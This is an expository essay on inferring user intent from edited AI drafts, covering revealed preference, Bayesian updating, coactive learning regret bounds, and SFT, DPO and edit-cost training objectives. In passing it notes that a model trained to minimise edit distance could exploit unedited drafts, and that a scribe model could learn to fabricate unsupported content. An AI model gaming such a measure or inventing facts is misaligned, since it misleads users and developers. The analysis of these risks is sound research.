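# Why the end state of a corrected output is weak evidence of intent

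## What can a corrected output tell us about what a person wanted?

Software now writes the first draft of many letters, medical notes, translations and programs, and a person corrects the draft before using it. Ordinary work therefore produces many corrected versions, and developers would like to use them to learn what users want. Whether they can depends on how much the finished text reveals about what the person wanted. Suppose a tenant asks a writing assistant for a letter to the landlord about a broken boiler. The tenant has two minutes before leaving for work, reads the letter once, changes "disappointed" to "concerned", and sends it.

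The draft, written y, is the letter the assistant proposed. The corrected output, or end state, written ȳ, is the letter as it stood when the tenant stopped editing. Intent is what the tenant wanted the letter to be or do, perhaps to get the boiler repaired without starting a quarrel. Researchers usually model intent as a utility function U, which assigns every possible letter a number, with higher numbers for better letters. The software has no access to U. The editing process is the ordered record of what happened between y and ȳ, including changes, reversals, pauses and abandoned attempts. The reachable set contains the letters the tenant could have produced with the skill, time and tools at hand. With only two minutes to edit, that set is small. It includes the draft and the draft with a few words swapped. It probably does not include a letter that opens with a deadline for the repair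 and keeps the complaint for the end, even if the tenant would have liked that letter better.

### Two forms of the assumption

The assumption that the finished version reveals the person's preferences has a strong form and a weak form, and Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) use both in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*. In the strong form, the end state is what the person wanted: no possible letter has a higher utility than ȳ. Misra and colleagues rely on this when they call edits "a reasonable sample of the desired behavior" and train a model to reproduce them. In the weak form, the end state is only better than the draft, so U(ȳ) > U(y). They use the weak form for users who "only partially improve" a response and leave it far from the best one. They trust edits at all because users need the result for themselves, whereas a paid annotator has no stake in the text. Coactive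 learning also starts from the weak form. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) built this theory, in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, for corrections that improve on a draft without being the best possible output.

For the boiler letter, the weak form commits a learner only to the claim that the tenant likes the letter better with "concerned" in it. The strong form also covers every other word, the length, the tone and the order of the paragraphs. The tenant made a decision about one word but may not have decided anything about the rest.

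A model that treats the whole end state as a target can also learn the wrong thing from deliberate changes. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined notes that an AI scribe drafted and clinicians edited for 30,000 medical encounters. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes contain at least one edit that the model's input didn't support, for instance because the clinician observed something without saying it aloud. The clinician presumably wanted that sentence in the note, but a model that learns to write such sentences without the observation behind them learns to make things up.

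### Revealed preference and the need to know the options

Economists have long made the same inference. In 1938 Paul Samuelson set out to rebuild the theory of consumer choice without referring to anything inside the consumer's head. His approach, revealed preference, infers what people prefer from what they choose. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on the foundations of economics, recounts that he largely succeeded on his own terms. If a person's choices satisfy a consistency condition, an economist can use them to rank all the options. The condition is roughly that someone who picks x when y is available never picks only y from another set that contains both.

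The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry on preferences, gives the simplest rule for constructing preferences from choices: X is at least as good as Y if and only if the person chooses X from some set of alternatives that also contains Y. For corrected outputs, the important condition is that Y was in the set. A shopper who takes a banana because the shop has run out of bread reveals no preference between bananas and bread. The tenant who sends ȳ has revealed that ȳ is at least as good as y, since y was also available, and may have revealed that ȳ is at least as good as the other letters in the reachable set. The restructured letter was outside that set, so the choice is no evidence about it. Revealed preference therefore supports the claim that ȳ is the best of what the person could reach, which is stronger than the weak form but weaker than the strong one. The strong form follows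 only if the reachable set contains the best letter of all.

The person must also know about the option. The economics chapter uses the end of *Romeo and Juliet* as its example. Romeo could elope with Juliet, who is alive, but he believes she is dead and takes poison. His choice does not show that he preferred death to eloping. Similarly, if a tenant does not know that the assistant would reorganise the letter on request, not asking for this does not show that the tenant preferred the existing structure.

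A defender of revealed preference can reply that "preference" is a technical term for whatever consistent choices reveal, in which case Romeo did prefer death. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* answers that economists cannot work with that definition, because their explanations also need people's beliefs and their preferences over things they never get to choose. Similarly, defining intent as whatever the person sends makes the strong form true but useless. The builder of a writing assistant already knows which letter the hurried tenant sent, and wants to know what to draft next time, when the tenant may have ten minutes.

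The options a person passes over can also affect what they choose. The Encyclopedia describes a dinner guest, Erna, who can take the last apple in a bowl or nothing. She politely takes nothing. If the bowl also holds an orange, she takes the apple. Her taste for apples hasn't changed, so a ranking inferred from her first choice would wrongly predict her second.

### How much an end state should change a belief

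These examples establish that an end state can mislead. They leave open how far it should move anyone's opinion, and for that the standard tool is Bayes' rule, here in the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives for a hypothesis and its rival. Let A and B be two hypotheses about intent, one of which must be true. Then

P(A | ȳ) = P(A) × P(ȳ | A) / [P(A) × P(ȳ | A) + P(B) × P(ȳ | B)]

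P(A) is the prior, the probability of A before anyone looks at the end state. P(ȳ | A) is the likelihood, the probability that a person with intent A would finish with exactly this text. The result, P(A | ȳ), is the probability of A once the end state is known. Written as odds, the rule is shorter:

P(A | ȳ) / P(B | ȳ) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(ȳ | A) / P(ȳ | B)]

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so evidence is weak when its ratio is near 1. As a rough guide, *Approximate Bayes factors* (1996) classes ratios between 1 and 3 as "not worth more than a bare mention", between 3 and 20 as "positive", and above 150 as "very strong".

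The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a tenant who was content with the letter (hypothesis A) would finish with this end state with probability 0.6, and that a tenant who wanted another structure but ran out of time (hypothesis B) would do so with probability 0.4. The second figure is high because in two minutes a dissatisfied person can do little except fix a word and send. If each hypothesis has a prior of one half, Bayes' rule gives 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20), so the probability of A rises from 50% to 60%. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which falls in the "bare mention" class.

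Now suppose that the software kept a full log, and that the log contains something the sent letter does not. The tenant rewrote the opening paragraph, restored the original, and only then changed the one word. Let the probability of this log be 0.02 under A and 0.2 under B. Both figures are small because a log is far more detailed than a letter, which makes any particular log improbable, and only their ratio matters. The probability of B becomes 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%. The ratio is now 10, and it favours the opposite hypothesis, although the landlord receives exactly the same letter. (The log already includes the end state, so it would be a mistake to multiply in the earlier 1.5 as well.)

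A log would be informative even if it didn't contain the abandoned paragraph. On the same numbers, the probability of the end state without that paragraph in the log is 0.58 under A and 0.2 under B, which puts A at about 74%. How much real logs add has to be measured.

The result depends on the prior. If the tenant has often praised the assistant's letters, so that A starts at 90%, the end state raises A to 93%, while the log with the abandoned paragraph lowers it to 47%. An observer who sees only the end state may be quite sure that the tenant was content but has learned almost nothing from the letter, because that confidence came from the earlier praise.

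### Where the information goes

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, tried to infer a person's preferences from a single snapshot of a room in which she had been acting, and their mathematics makes the loss easy to see. The probability of an end state under some intent is a sum over every process that could have led there:

P(ȳ | intent) = Σ P(process | intent), over all processes that end in ȳ

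A contented tenant and a frustrated one can both reach ȳ, the first directly and the second by rewriting and restoring. An observer who sees only ȳ knows the two totals but can't tell how the tenant got there.

End states can still be informative. In Shah and colleagues' main example, a robot enters a room that a woman named Alice has been crossing and finds a fragile vase intact in the middle. Intact vases are much more common if Alice minds breaking them, so the likelihood ratio is well away from 1, and the simulated robot learned to walk around the vase without being told to. The room's carpets look the same whether or not Alice minds walking on them, so their condition carries almost no information about her wishes. The experiments took place in small simulated worlds whose workings the algorithm knew in advance, which is much more than anyone knows about a person editing a letter. When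 the researchers moved the vase far from any route Alice would have taken, the algorithm inferred almost nothing from its being intact, and the robot broke it. Similarly, if the tenant had no time to reach a paragraph, the fact that it is unchanged is almost no evidence of what the tenant wanted.

The reachable set enters through the likelihood. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, use a common model in which a person picks better options more often, though not always:

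P(ȳ | U, C) = exp(β U(ȳ)) / Σ exp(β U(y′)), over all y′ in C

Here C is the set of options the person had, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better ones. If C contains only the draft and versions with a word or two changed, a tenant who wanted another structure can't choose it. Both kinds of tenant then choose among the same few letters in much the same way, so the likelihood ratio stays near 1. If the tenant has a free evening, C also includes the restructured letter, which a tenant who wanted it would usually write. If the chance of stopping at one changed word then drops from 0.4 to 0.05 under B, the likelihood ratio is 12 and the probability of A rises to 92%. The one-word correction is then fairly good evidence, but only if the observer knows about the free evening. A learner with wrong assumptions about the options can be badly wrong about what the person wanted.

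### Why people stop short of what they want

Lack of time is one form of a more general cause, which is effort. Following Herbert Simon, *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* notes that people may reasonably limit how much they deliberate and so settle for a worse option than they could have had. Another cause is the draft's influence. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) describe how human corrections in Amazon's translation work "stay tied to" the vocabulary and syntax of the system that produced the draft. Some faults survive because nobody notices them, as when a tenant who reads the letter once misses a wrong flat number. The end state can also reflect other people's wishes. For example, Amazon's style guide for Hindi requires conversational transliterations in place of formal Sanskrit-derived words, whatever the individual translator prefers. And a person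 may see exactly what is wrong but be unable to fix it, which is why Shivaswamy and Joachims allow for users who cannot produce the best output by hand.

Effort, unnoticed faults and inability mostly weaken the strong form of the assumption. The tenant's one-word correction still improves the letter, even if much else remains wrong with it. An instruction from someone else can undermine the weak form as well, because the editor may privately think the required change makes the text worse.

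A low number of edits is also hard to interpret. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) reports that writers with an AI assistant made fewer edits than writers without one but spent about as long on the task. The study interprets this as a shift of effort from the wording to the content. Someone who saw only the number of edits could easily have concluded that the writers were satisfied with the text.

A draft can also change the intent itself. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had written about social media with a deliberately opinionated assistant, and analysed logs from 1,291 writing sessions. Topics that the assistant suggested tended to appear in the finished essays, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The interviewed writers did not notice the influence and felt in full control because they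 could always edit the final text. The suggestions appeared while people were typing, so the study did not directly test the effect of a complete draft. But if a complete draft works in a similar way, the end state could match what the person wanted when they finished but not what they wanted when they started. Bayes' rule can be applied to either intent, but it can't determine which one a learner should serve.

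## How much can be learned if a correction is only an improvement?

Suppose the software infers from the tenant's correction only that the letter is better with "concerned" than with "disappointed". One such comparison teaches it little, but comparisons add up over thousands of letters. Shivaswamy and Joachims showed that a learner that receives only small improvements can come close to the best possible output, as long as it keeps receiving them.

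### The protocol

Coactive learning proceeds in rounds. In round t the user makes a request xₜ, such as a search query or an instruction to write a letter, and the software answers with a draft yₜ. The user returns a corrected output ȳₜ. The software then adjusts its estimate of what the user likes, and the next round begins. Utility now depends on the request as well as the output, so the weak form of the assumption becomes

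U(xₜ, ȳₜ) > U(xₜ, yₜ)

whenever a better output exists. The software never receives a rating, only the two versions.

In one of Shivaswamy and Joachims' examples, a person runs a wiki page through a machine translator and corrects some of the result. In another, a search engine lists pages A, B, C and D, and the user clicks on B and D, which suggests that the order B, D, A, C would have been better. In a third, a service recommends one film and the user browses and rents another. There may have been a still better film that the user never came across.

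They model the user as searching approximately for the best output within a "user-defined subset" of all possible outputs. This subset is the reachable set. The learner does not need to know what is in it, which is an advantage over the choice model of Freedman and colleagues.

Regret compares the learner's draft, yₜ, with yₜ∗, the best of all possible outputs for request xₜ. The user may be unable to produce yₜ∗. The learner's regret in that round is U(xₜ, yₜ∗) − U(xₜ, yₜ), the utility the user loses by getting the draft instead of the best output. Average regret, REG, is the mean over T rounds.

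Since an improvement can be tiny, the theory also needs a measure of its size. A correction is strictly α-informative, for some α above 0 and no greater than 1, if

U(xₜ, ȳₜ) − U(xₜ, yₜ) ≥ α [U(xₜ, yₜ∗) − U(xₜ, yₜ)]

The user closes at least a fraction α of the gap between the draft and the best output. Suppose the draft letter has utility 0.3, the letter the tenant sends has 0.45, and the best possible letter has 0.9. The tenant has closed 0.15 of a gap of 0.6, so α can be at most 0.25. If α were 1, the user would have to close the whole gap, which is the strong form of the assumption.

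People do not close a fixed fraction of the gap every time, and sometimes they make a text worse. Shivaswamy and Joachims therefore subtract a slack term ξₜ, which is zero or positive:

U(xₜ, ȳₜ) − U(xₜ, yₜ) ≥ α [U(xₜ, yₜ∗) − U(xₜ, yₜ)] − ξₜ

If the tenant's change had lowered the letter's value from 0.3 to 0.25, then with α at 0.25 the slack ξ would have to be 0.2. With enough slack the inequality fits any behaviour, so it constrains nothing unless the slack is limited. The algorithm doesn't take α or ξ as an input; they are used only to analyse how well it performs. A looser version of the condition requires the improvement to hold only on average over the corrections a user might make, which allows for a competent editor who occasionally makes a bad correction.

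### The preference perceptron

The simplest coactive algorithm describes each output by a list of numbers, its features φ(x, y). For a letter these might be its length, its formality and whether it sets a deadline. The user's utility is a weighted sum of the features, U(x, y) = w∗·φ(x, y), where w∗ is the user's own list of weights and the learner has no access to it. The learner keeps an estimate w, which starts at zero. In each round it shows the output with the highest estimated utility w·φ(x, y), receives the correction, and updates:

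wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + φ(xₜ, ȳₜ) − φ(xₜ, yₜ)

If the tenant's corrections keep making letters less confrontational, the weight on confrontation falls until the drafts themselves change. Shivaswamy and Joachims call this the preference perceptron and prove that, for any α,

REG ≤ (1/αT) Σ ξₜ + 2R‖w∗‖ / (α√T)

R is the greatest length that a feature vector can have, and ‖w∗‖ is the length of the user's weight vector.

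In the proof, let dₜ = φ(xₜ, ȳₜ) − φ(xₜ, yₜ) be the change in features that the user makes in round t, and let v be the learner's weights after all T rounds. The weights start at zero and the learner adds dₜ in each round, so v is the sum of all the dₜ.

1. The weights cannot grow quickly. Expanding the square gives ‖wₜ₊₁‖² = ‖wₜ‖² + 2wₜ·dₜ + ‖dₜ‖². The middle term is zero or negative, because the learner showed the output that scored highest under wₜ, so the correction cannot score higher. The last term is at most (2R)², because dₜ is the difference of two vectors of length at most R. Each round therefore adds at most 4R² to the squared length, and after T rounds ‖v‖ ≤ 2R√T.

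2. The product w∗·v equals the total improvement. Each w∗·dₜ is U(xₜ, ȳₜ) − U(xₜ, yₜ), the amount by which the user improved the draft, and w∗·v adds these up.

3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w∗·v is at most ‖w∗‖ times ‖v‖. The total improvement over all rounds is therefore at most 2R‖w∗‖√T.

4. By the α-informative condition, the total improvement is at least α times the total regret, minus the total slack. So α times the total regret is at most 2R‖w∗‖√T + Σ ξₜ. Dividing by αT gives the bound.

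The third step explains why small corrections are enough. If a user kept improving drafts by a fixed amount, the total improvement would grow in proportion to T, but it can grow only in proportion to √T. The improvements must therefore get smaller on average. If each correction closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, the gap must also shrink on average.

In general no algorithm can achieve a faster rate. Shivaswamy and Joachims construct T requests with nothing in common, so that a correction to one is no help with the next. Each request has two possible outputs, and whichever ones an algorithm shows, there is some user who would have preferred the other every time. The corrections in this example are perfect, with α equal to 1, and the learner still loses 2/√T per round. With R and ‖w∗‖ both equal to 1, that is exactly the upper bound. Weak corrections therefore multiply the regret bound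 by 1/α, but even perfect ones would not improve the worst-case rate. (Some variants of the problem are easier. For losses that are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards at no less than a fixed rate, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2015), in *Coactive Learning*, give an algorithm whose average regret falls as log(T)/T.)

The factor 1/α can make the bound much looser. If R = ‖w∗‖ = 1, utilities lie between −1 and 1 and the regret in a round is at most 2. After 10,000 rounds, the second term of the bound is 0.04 for a user who closes half the gap each time (α = 0.5). For a user who closes a twentieth of it (α = 0.05), the term is 0.4, and bringing it down to 0.04 would take a million rounds. A mean slack of 0.05 adds even more to the bound, 0.1 at α = 0.5 and 1.0 at α = 0.05, and further rounds do not reduce it. For the user with α = 0.05, the total is then 1.4 out of a possible 2, so the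 bound guarantees little. Retraining only after every 100 corrections makes the second term ten times larger.

These are upper limits on regret, and a learner may do much better. In Shivaswamy and Joachims' simulations of web search, lowering α from 1.0 to 0.1 raised regret by much less than a factor of ten, since many of the simulated corrections were better than the condition required. In another version, the simulated users ranked pages by human relevance labels that no set of weights could reproduce exactly. Regret then levelled off above zero, as the slack term predicts.

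### Where the guarantee stops

Suppose the tenant leaves a flawed draft unedited. The improvement is zero, so the slack must be at least α times the gap between the draft and the best letter. The bound divides slack by α, so α cancels and the round contributes its whole gap. For such rounds, the theorem gives only the trivial result that the regret is at most itself. If a quarter of all drafts go out unedited with a gap of 0.6, they add 0.15 to the bound no matter how many rounds follow.

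The algorithm also learns nothing from drafts that people leave alone. The two versions have the same features, so the update is zero and the algorithm produces the same kind of draft next time. If the draft was the best possible letter, a zero update is correct and no slack is needed. But people leave drafts alone for many other reasons, and the data look the same either way, so nobody can calculate the slack from a file of corrections.

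The problem can also get worse as the learner improves. Suppose wording accounts for 0.15 of the tenant's gap of 0.6, and paragraph order accounts for the other 0.45. The tenant can fix the wording in two minutes but has no time to reorder the paragraphs. After some weeks the assistant gets the wording right and the tenant stops making corrections, so feedback that was 0.25-informative at the start becomes an empty edit with a large slack. The drafts stay 0.45 below the best letter because no correction has ever changed the weight on paragraph order.

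A learner can also have low regret without knowing what someone wants, because the theorem concerns the quality of the drafts and does not imply that w comes close to w∗. If the tenant writes only to the landlord, the learner's weights for letters to friends can be quite wrong without causing any regret until the tenant asks for such a letter.

The proof also assumes that the learner's features include everything the user cares about. *Coactive Critiquing* (Teso, Dragone and Passerini, 2017) analyzes the case where some are missing. Let ηₜ be the part of the user's improvement that comes from features the learner lacks. The first term of the bound then becomes (1/αT) Σ (ξₜ + ηₜ), so a user with perfectly consistent tastes can look careless. The paper's remedy is to ask the user for a reason. For example, a user planning a trip to New York replaces Central Park with the Museum of Modern Art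 and explains that they prefer indoor activities in winter. The algorithm then adds "indoors and in winter" as a new feature. To spare the user effort, it asks only when no set of weights on the existing features can account for all the corrections so far.

The algorithm was tested on an artificial problem with 50 features and simulated users who made the smallest change they saw as an improvement. It started with two features and reached a median loss of zero after 41 rounds, when it had acquired about 30. Ordinary coactive learning took 11 rounds with all 50 features, and never reached zero with 80% of them or fewer. Swapping a park for a museum has many possible explanations, and in these simulations it helped to have the user's stated reason as well as the corrected plan.

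### What a better choice would add

Recent theory has concentrated on a stronger assumption, that the user picks the best option from a list the learner can see, a problem called online inverse linear optimization. The choice beats everything else on the list, so a single round supplies many comparisons. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) gives an efficient algorithm whose total regret grows as n ln T, where n is the number of features and T is the number of rounds. With five features and a million rounds, n ln T is about 69, while √T, the growth rate for the perceptron, is 1,000 (both figures leave out constant factors). This is consistent with the lower bound above, because that bound's example has as many features as rounds.

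Total regret need not grow with T if the user always picks the best option. Under that condition, a 2026 method by Gupta and colleagues keeps total regret below a constant times √d for every T, where d is the number of features and the weights lie in a ball of radius 1. Sakaue (2026) builds on this method in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization*. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (2026) also requires every choice to be optimal.

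Sakaue extends the method to users who don't always choose the best option. If d is the number of features and D is the user's total shortfall from the best options, the learner's regret is at most of the order of √d + d^¼ √D. This regret is measured against the user's actual choices. Suppose there are 16 features and a hurried user's choices fall short by 0.05 on average over 10,000 rounds, so that D is 500. With the unknown constant set to 1, the bound is about 49 in total, or 0.005 per round. Measured against the best options, the bound also includes the user's own 500 and rises to 0.055 per round. The learner can therefore do almost as well as the user and still fall short of the best options by about as much as the user does.

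The coactive bound behaves in the same way at α = 1, where the slack is the distance between the correction and the best output, and the bound includes all of it. The theory can show a learner overtaking a user whose every correction falls short of the best output only if α is below 1 and the user keeps improving the drafts. The inverse methods also need the list of options. That list may be available for a search page or a shop, but for an edited letter it would be the reachable set, which software does not normally record.

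### Do people's corrections improve on the draft?

Shivaswamy and Joachims checked their basic assumption with recordings from a user study that Joachims and colleagues published in 2007. Sixteen undergraduates each answered ten questions with Google. To make a "corrected" ranking, the researchers took the results of a student's first query on a question and moved to the top every page the student clicked on while working on that question, including pages found through later queries. Five assessors separately judged the pages' relevance, and the researchers scored the original and corrected rankings on the relevance of their top ten results, giving higher positions more weight.

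The inferred ranking was better than the original on about 60% of queries and worse on about 10%. On the remaining 30% or so the scores were equal, mostly because the student had clicked on the top result or on nothing, which left the two rankings the same. Shivaswamy and Joachims point out that a learner can easily detect and discard such cases. This keeps useless pairs out of the training data, but it doesn't remove the regret if the ranking was poor.

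The study is most useful because the researchers altered the drafts. About a third of the students received Google's top ten results in reverse order, and another third received them with the first two swapped. On an ordinary results page, better results tend to be higher up, so a click on the top result may reflect the student's judgement or only the result's position. Reversing the list separates position from quality while the question, and presumably what the student wants to find, stays the same. If students had simply accepted whatever came first, their clicks could not have repaired the reversed lists, but the inferred preferences remained accurate in all three groups. A learner's drafts also vary in quality as it learns, and a poor draft is easier to improve on, though it may make good results harder to find.

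The study was small, with sixteen students, and it recorded clicks rather than edits. The researchers, not the students, constructed the "corrected" ranking from a record of the whole search, so the study supports learning from what people do along the way at least as much as learning from a finished product.

*Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) describes robots whose users do produce the corrections themselves. The robots planned paths for carrying objects, such as a knife that should stay away from people or a carton of eggs that should stay near the table. Few people can demonstrate an ideal movement for an arm with seven joints, but most can improve a bad one. Users could pick a better path from a ranked list, push the arm at one point on its path while its motors cancelled out gravity, or drag a point on the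 path to a new place in a simulator.

Jain and colleagues compared a version of the preference perceptron with a learner that treated every correction as the ideal path. Experts had scored 3,400 paths from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured how close each learner's top choice came to the best available path, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The perceptron averaged 0.89 on supermarket checkout tasks and 0.85 on household tasks, while the other learner averaged 0.45 and 0.54. The researchers attribute the second learner's worse results to contradictory examples, since a mediocre early correction still counted as ideal after the user had supplied a better one. The two learners also used different update rules, so the assumption that corrections are ideal may not account for the whole difference.

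In a small trial with the real robots, five students trained one called Baxter on ten tasks and were told to continue until they were satisfied with its top-ranked path. They needed about five corrections and five and a half minutes per task. When they later scored the paths they had trained, their averages ranged from 3.0 to 4.4 out of 5, so they had evidently been satisfied enough to stop while still seeing room for improvement.

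### From weights to language models

A language model has no short list of features with a weight on each, so the perceptron's proof does not apply to it. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, replaced the weighted sum with any scoring function h that a program can learn from pairs of texts. For each pair, they define the loss as the utility given up by choosing the text that h scores higher. It is negative when h chooses correctly. If L is the total loss over T rounds, then

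REG ≤ (1/αT) Σ ξₜ + L/(αT)

The draft is the output that h scores highest, so h never scores the correction above the draft, and the loss on each pair equals the improvement the user made. The α-informative condition then converts improvements into regret, as before. For the perceptron, L is at most 2R‖w∗‖√T, which gives the original theorem. No such formula is available for a neural network, so the theorem shows only that coactive learning works if the network learns to rank pairs well.

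Tucker and colleagues' algorithm, CoRLL, samples k responses from the model and shows the user the one that scores highest under the model's implied reward. After the user edits this draft, CoRLL stores the edited version as better than the draft and updates the model with direct preference optimization, a method that makes the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected one. They tried it on three tasks: continuing film reviews in a positive tone with a 124-million-parameter model, summarising Reddit posts with a 7-billion-parameter model, and answering requests as a helpful assistant with a 13-billion-parameter model.

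The edits in these experiments came from a second language model, the "expert", rather than from people. The researchers had trained it on each task's data. For the minimal form of feedback in the two larger tasks, they drew five new responses from the expert and returned the worst one that still beat the draft. In another form, the expert rewrote only the last 5, 10 or 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). The learner improved in every case, even with five-token rewrites. GPT-4, acting as judge, chose the trained summariser over the original model 67% of the time, compared with 56% for a model trained on the more usual feedback, in which a judge picks the better of two of the model's own responses. For the assistant, the figures were 59% and 54%.

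Some of that advantage probably comes from the editor being a stronger writer than the learner. The minimal corrections are complete texts, so they give the learner examples of good writing that it could not yet produce, whereas the usual feedback only ranks its own attempts. A tenant with two minutes to spare doesn't supply anything comparable. The texts also aren't based on the draft, so they can't reproduce how closely a human editor keeps to it.

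CoRLL also seemed to tolerate many wrong labels. When the expert failed to beat the draft, the researchers normally skipped the example, but in some runs they returned the expert's best attempt anyway and labelled it an improvement. By the end, more than 35% of the labels for summaries and more than 45% of those for the assistant were wrong, yet the win rates hardly changed. In theory, the slack depends on how much worse a correction makes the text, and the expert's best failed attempt may be only slightly worse than a good draft. The experiment therefore shows tolerance of many mistakes that were probably small, and doesn't test an editor who repeatedly makes the same serious mistake. Skipping the failures is also easier in a simulation, where the researchers can look up the true reward, than in a file of human edits.

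In their later theory of learning from edits, Misra and colleagues also leave a study with human editors to future work. Such a study would have to deal with corrections that add facts missing from the request x, as clinicians' corrections did in the notes that Jeong and colleagues examined. A correction of this kind can be highly α-informative, but its value depends on the missing fact. The simulated expert worked from the same prompt as the model it corrected, so it had no such facts to add.

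## What do the usual ways of training on edits assume about the editor?

Suppose a company's writing assistant has drafted thousands of letters, and the company has kept the request x, the draft y and the corrected output ȳ for each one. Misra and colleagues compare three ways of training a language model on such records: training it to write ȳ, to favour ȳ over y, or to write drafts that need fewer changes. Each method relies on a different assumption about what the end state means.

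### Three objectives

Let π(y | x) be the probability that a model answers request x with text y, and let π_ref be the model that wrote the original drafts. Supervised fine-tuning looks for the model π that maximises

(1/n) Σ log π(ȳᵢ | xᵢ)

over the n records. The draft does not appear in this formula. If the tenant changed one word in a letter of 150, training raises the probability of all 150 words, as if the tenant had written every one. This is the strong form of the assumption, that the end state is what the person wanted.

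The second method turns each record into a preference pair that marks ȳ as better than y, so it relies only on the weak form.

The third method treats the edit distance between y and ȳ as a cost. The developer first fits a function f that predicts how much editing a draft will need, and then looks for the model that minimises the average of

f(x, y) + β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The second term penalises moving away from the original model, and β sets how heavily. The wording of the end state now matters only through the number of changes. Swapping "disappointed" for "concerned" counts as one change, and so does correcting a wrong flat number, although the second mistake could send the engineer to the wrong door. A draft that the tenant leaves alone counts as perfect, which a model trained to minimise changes could learn to exploit.

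### Direct preference optimization

For the second method, Misra and colleagues use direct preference optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which each text has a reward r and a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. Developers used to fit a separate reward model to people's choices and then train the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from π_ref. That second problem has an exact solution:

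π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1, and nobody can compute it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues solve the equation for the reward instead, which gives r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z. The choice probability depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same request, so Z cancels. For an edited draft, DPO therefore maximises the average of

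log σ( β log [π(ȳ | x)/π_ref(ȳ | x)] − β log [π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] )

No separate reward model is needed. Each training step raises the probability of ȳ and lowers that of y, and the step is larger when the model still ranks y above ȳ.

DPO gives the tenant's unchanged words much less weight than supervised fine-tuning does, because it compares the log-probabilities of the two letters. A letter's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Everything before "concerned" is identical in both letters, so those terms cancel exactly. The later words are the same but follow slightly different text, so their terms nearly cancel, leaving mostly the effect of the one decision the tenant made.

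But the objective rewards only a wider gap in probability between the correction and the draft. The gap also widens when both become less probable and the draft falls faster, which is called likelihood displacement. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports that earlier researchers produced this effect in controlled settings with pairs that differed by a small edit distance. In its own, more general experiments, edit distance did not predict the effect, but the similarity of the two texts in the model's internal representations did. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reviews this work and notes that displacement can do particular harm in mathematics, where few answers are correct. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) deliberately makes its pairs close. It uses a stronger model to revise drafts lightly, so that the two texts differ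 in little besides the improvement, as is often already the case with human corrections.

### Two assumptions about the editor

Misra and colleagues define the goal of training through editing itself. Let c(x, y) be the average edit distance when users correct draft y. The preferred distribution, π*, is then proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · exp(−c(x, y)/β)

A text is more probable under π* if people would change it less and if the original model was likely to write it. This probability differs from the utility U of the earlier sections. If tenants in a hurry send badly organised letters almost unchanged, those letters have a low c and are more probable under π*. A model could therefore match π* exactly and still write letters that most tenants would have preferred in a different order.

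The editor enters as q(ȳ | x, y), the probability that a user who receives y finishes with ȳ. The first assumption is the balance equation:

q(ȳ | x, y) / q(y | x, ȳ) = π*(ȳ | x) / π*(y | x)

Suppose the letter with "concerned" is three times as probable under π* as the one with "disappointed". Then tenants must change "disappointed" to "concerned" three times as often as they make the opposite change, perhaps in 30% and 10% of cases. Rates of 3% and 1% fit equally well, so the equation can hold even if tenants make mistakes and rarely edit. But a reliable editor, who often makes the first change and never the second, satisfies it only if π* gives the "disappointed" letter zero probability.

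The balance equation justifies using DPO on edits. In ordinary preference data, both texts come from the model, but here a person wrote one by editing the other. Misra and colleagues show that under the balance equation the pairs still follow the Bradley–Terry model, with lower editing cost taking the place of higher reward. A single correction may make a letter worse, as long as such mistakes occur at the rate the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

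The second assumption is that, from any draft, the user has probability at least γ > 0 of producing the best response, defined as the most probable text under π*. Even if γ is small, this puts the best response in the reachable set of every draft. A tenant who never has time to move paragraphs does not satisfy the assumption, because they will never turn a draft into the best letter if its paragraphs are in a different order.

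### One round of editing and many

Misra and colleagues prove that editing moves texts towards π* by a factor that depends on γ. The Markov chain interpretation and the numbers below are not in their paper. A Markov chain is a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. Here the states are letters and each step is one round of editing.

1. The balance equation can be rearranged as π*(y) q(ȳ | y) = π*(ȳ) q(y | ȳ), leaving out x. For Markov chains this condition is called detailed balance.

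2. Summing both sides over all drafts y gives Σ π*(y) q(ȳ | y) = π*(ȳ). If the drafts already follow π*, the edited letters follow it too, so further editing leaves the distribution where it is.

3. Now take two letters, one drafted by the model and one drawn from π*. In each round, each letter becomes the best response with probability at least γ, and the two random processes can be set up so that this happens to both letters at once. From then on they can change together. The probability that they still differ after n rounds is at most (1 − γ)ⁿ.

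4. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any set of texts, on a scale from 0 to 1. It cannot exceed the probability that the two letters differ, so after n rounds it is at most (1 − γ)ⁿ.

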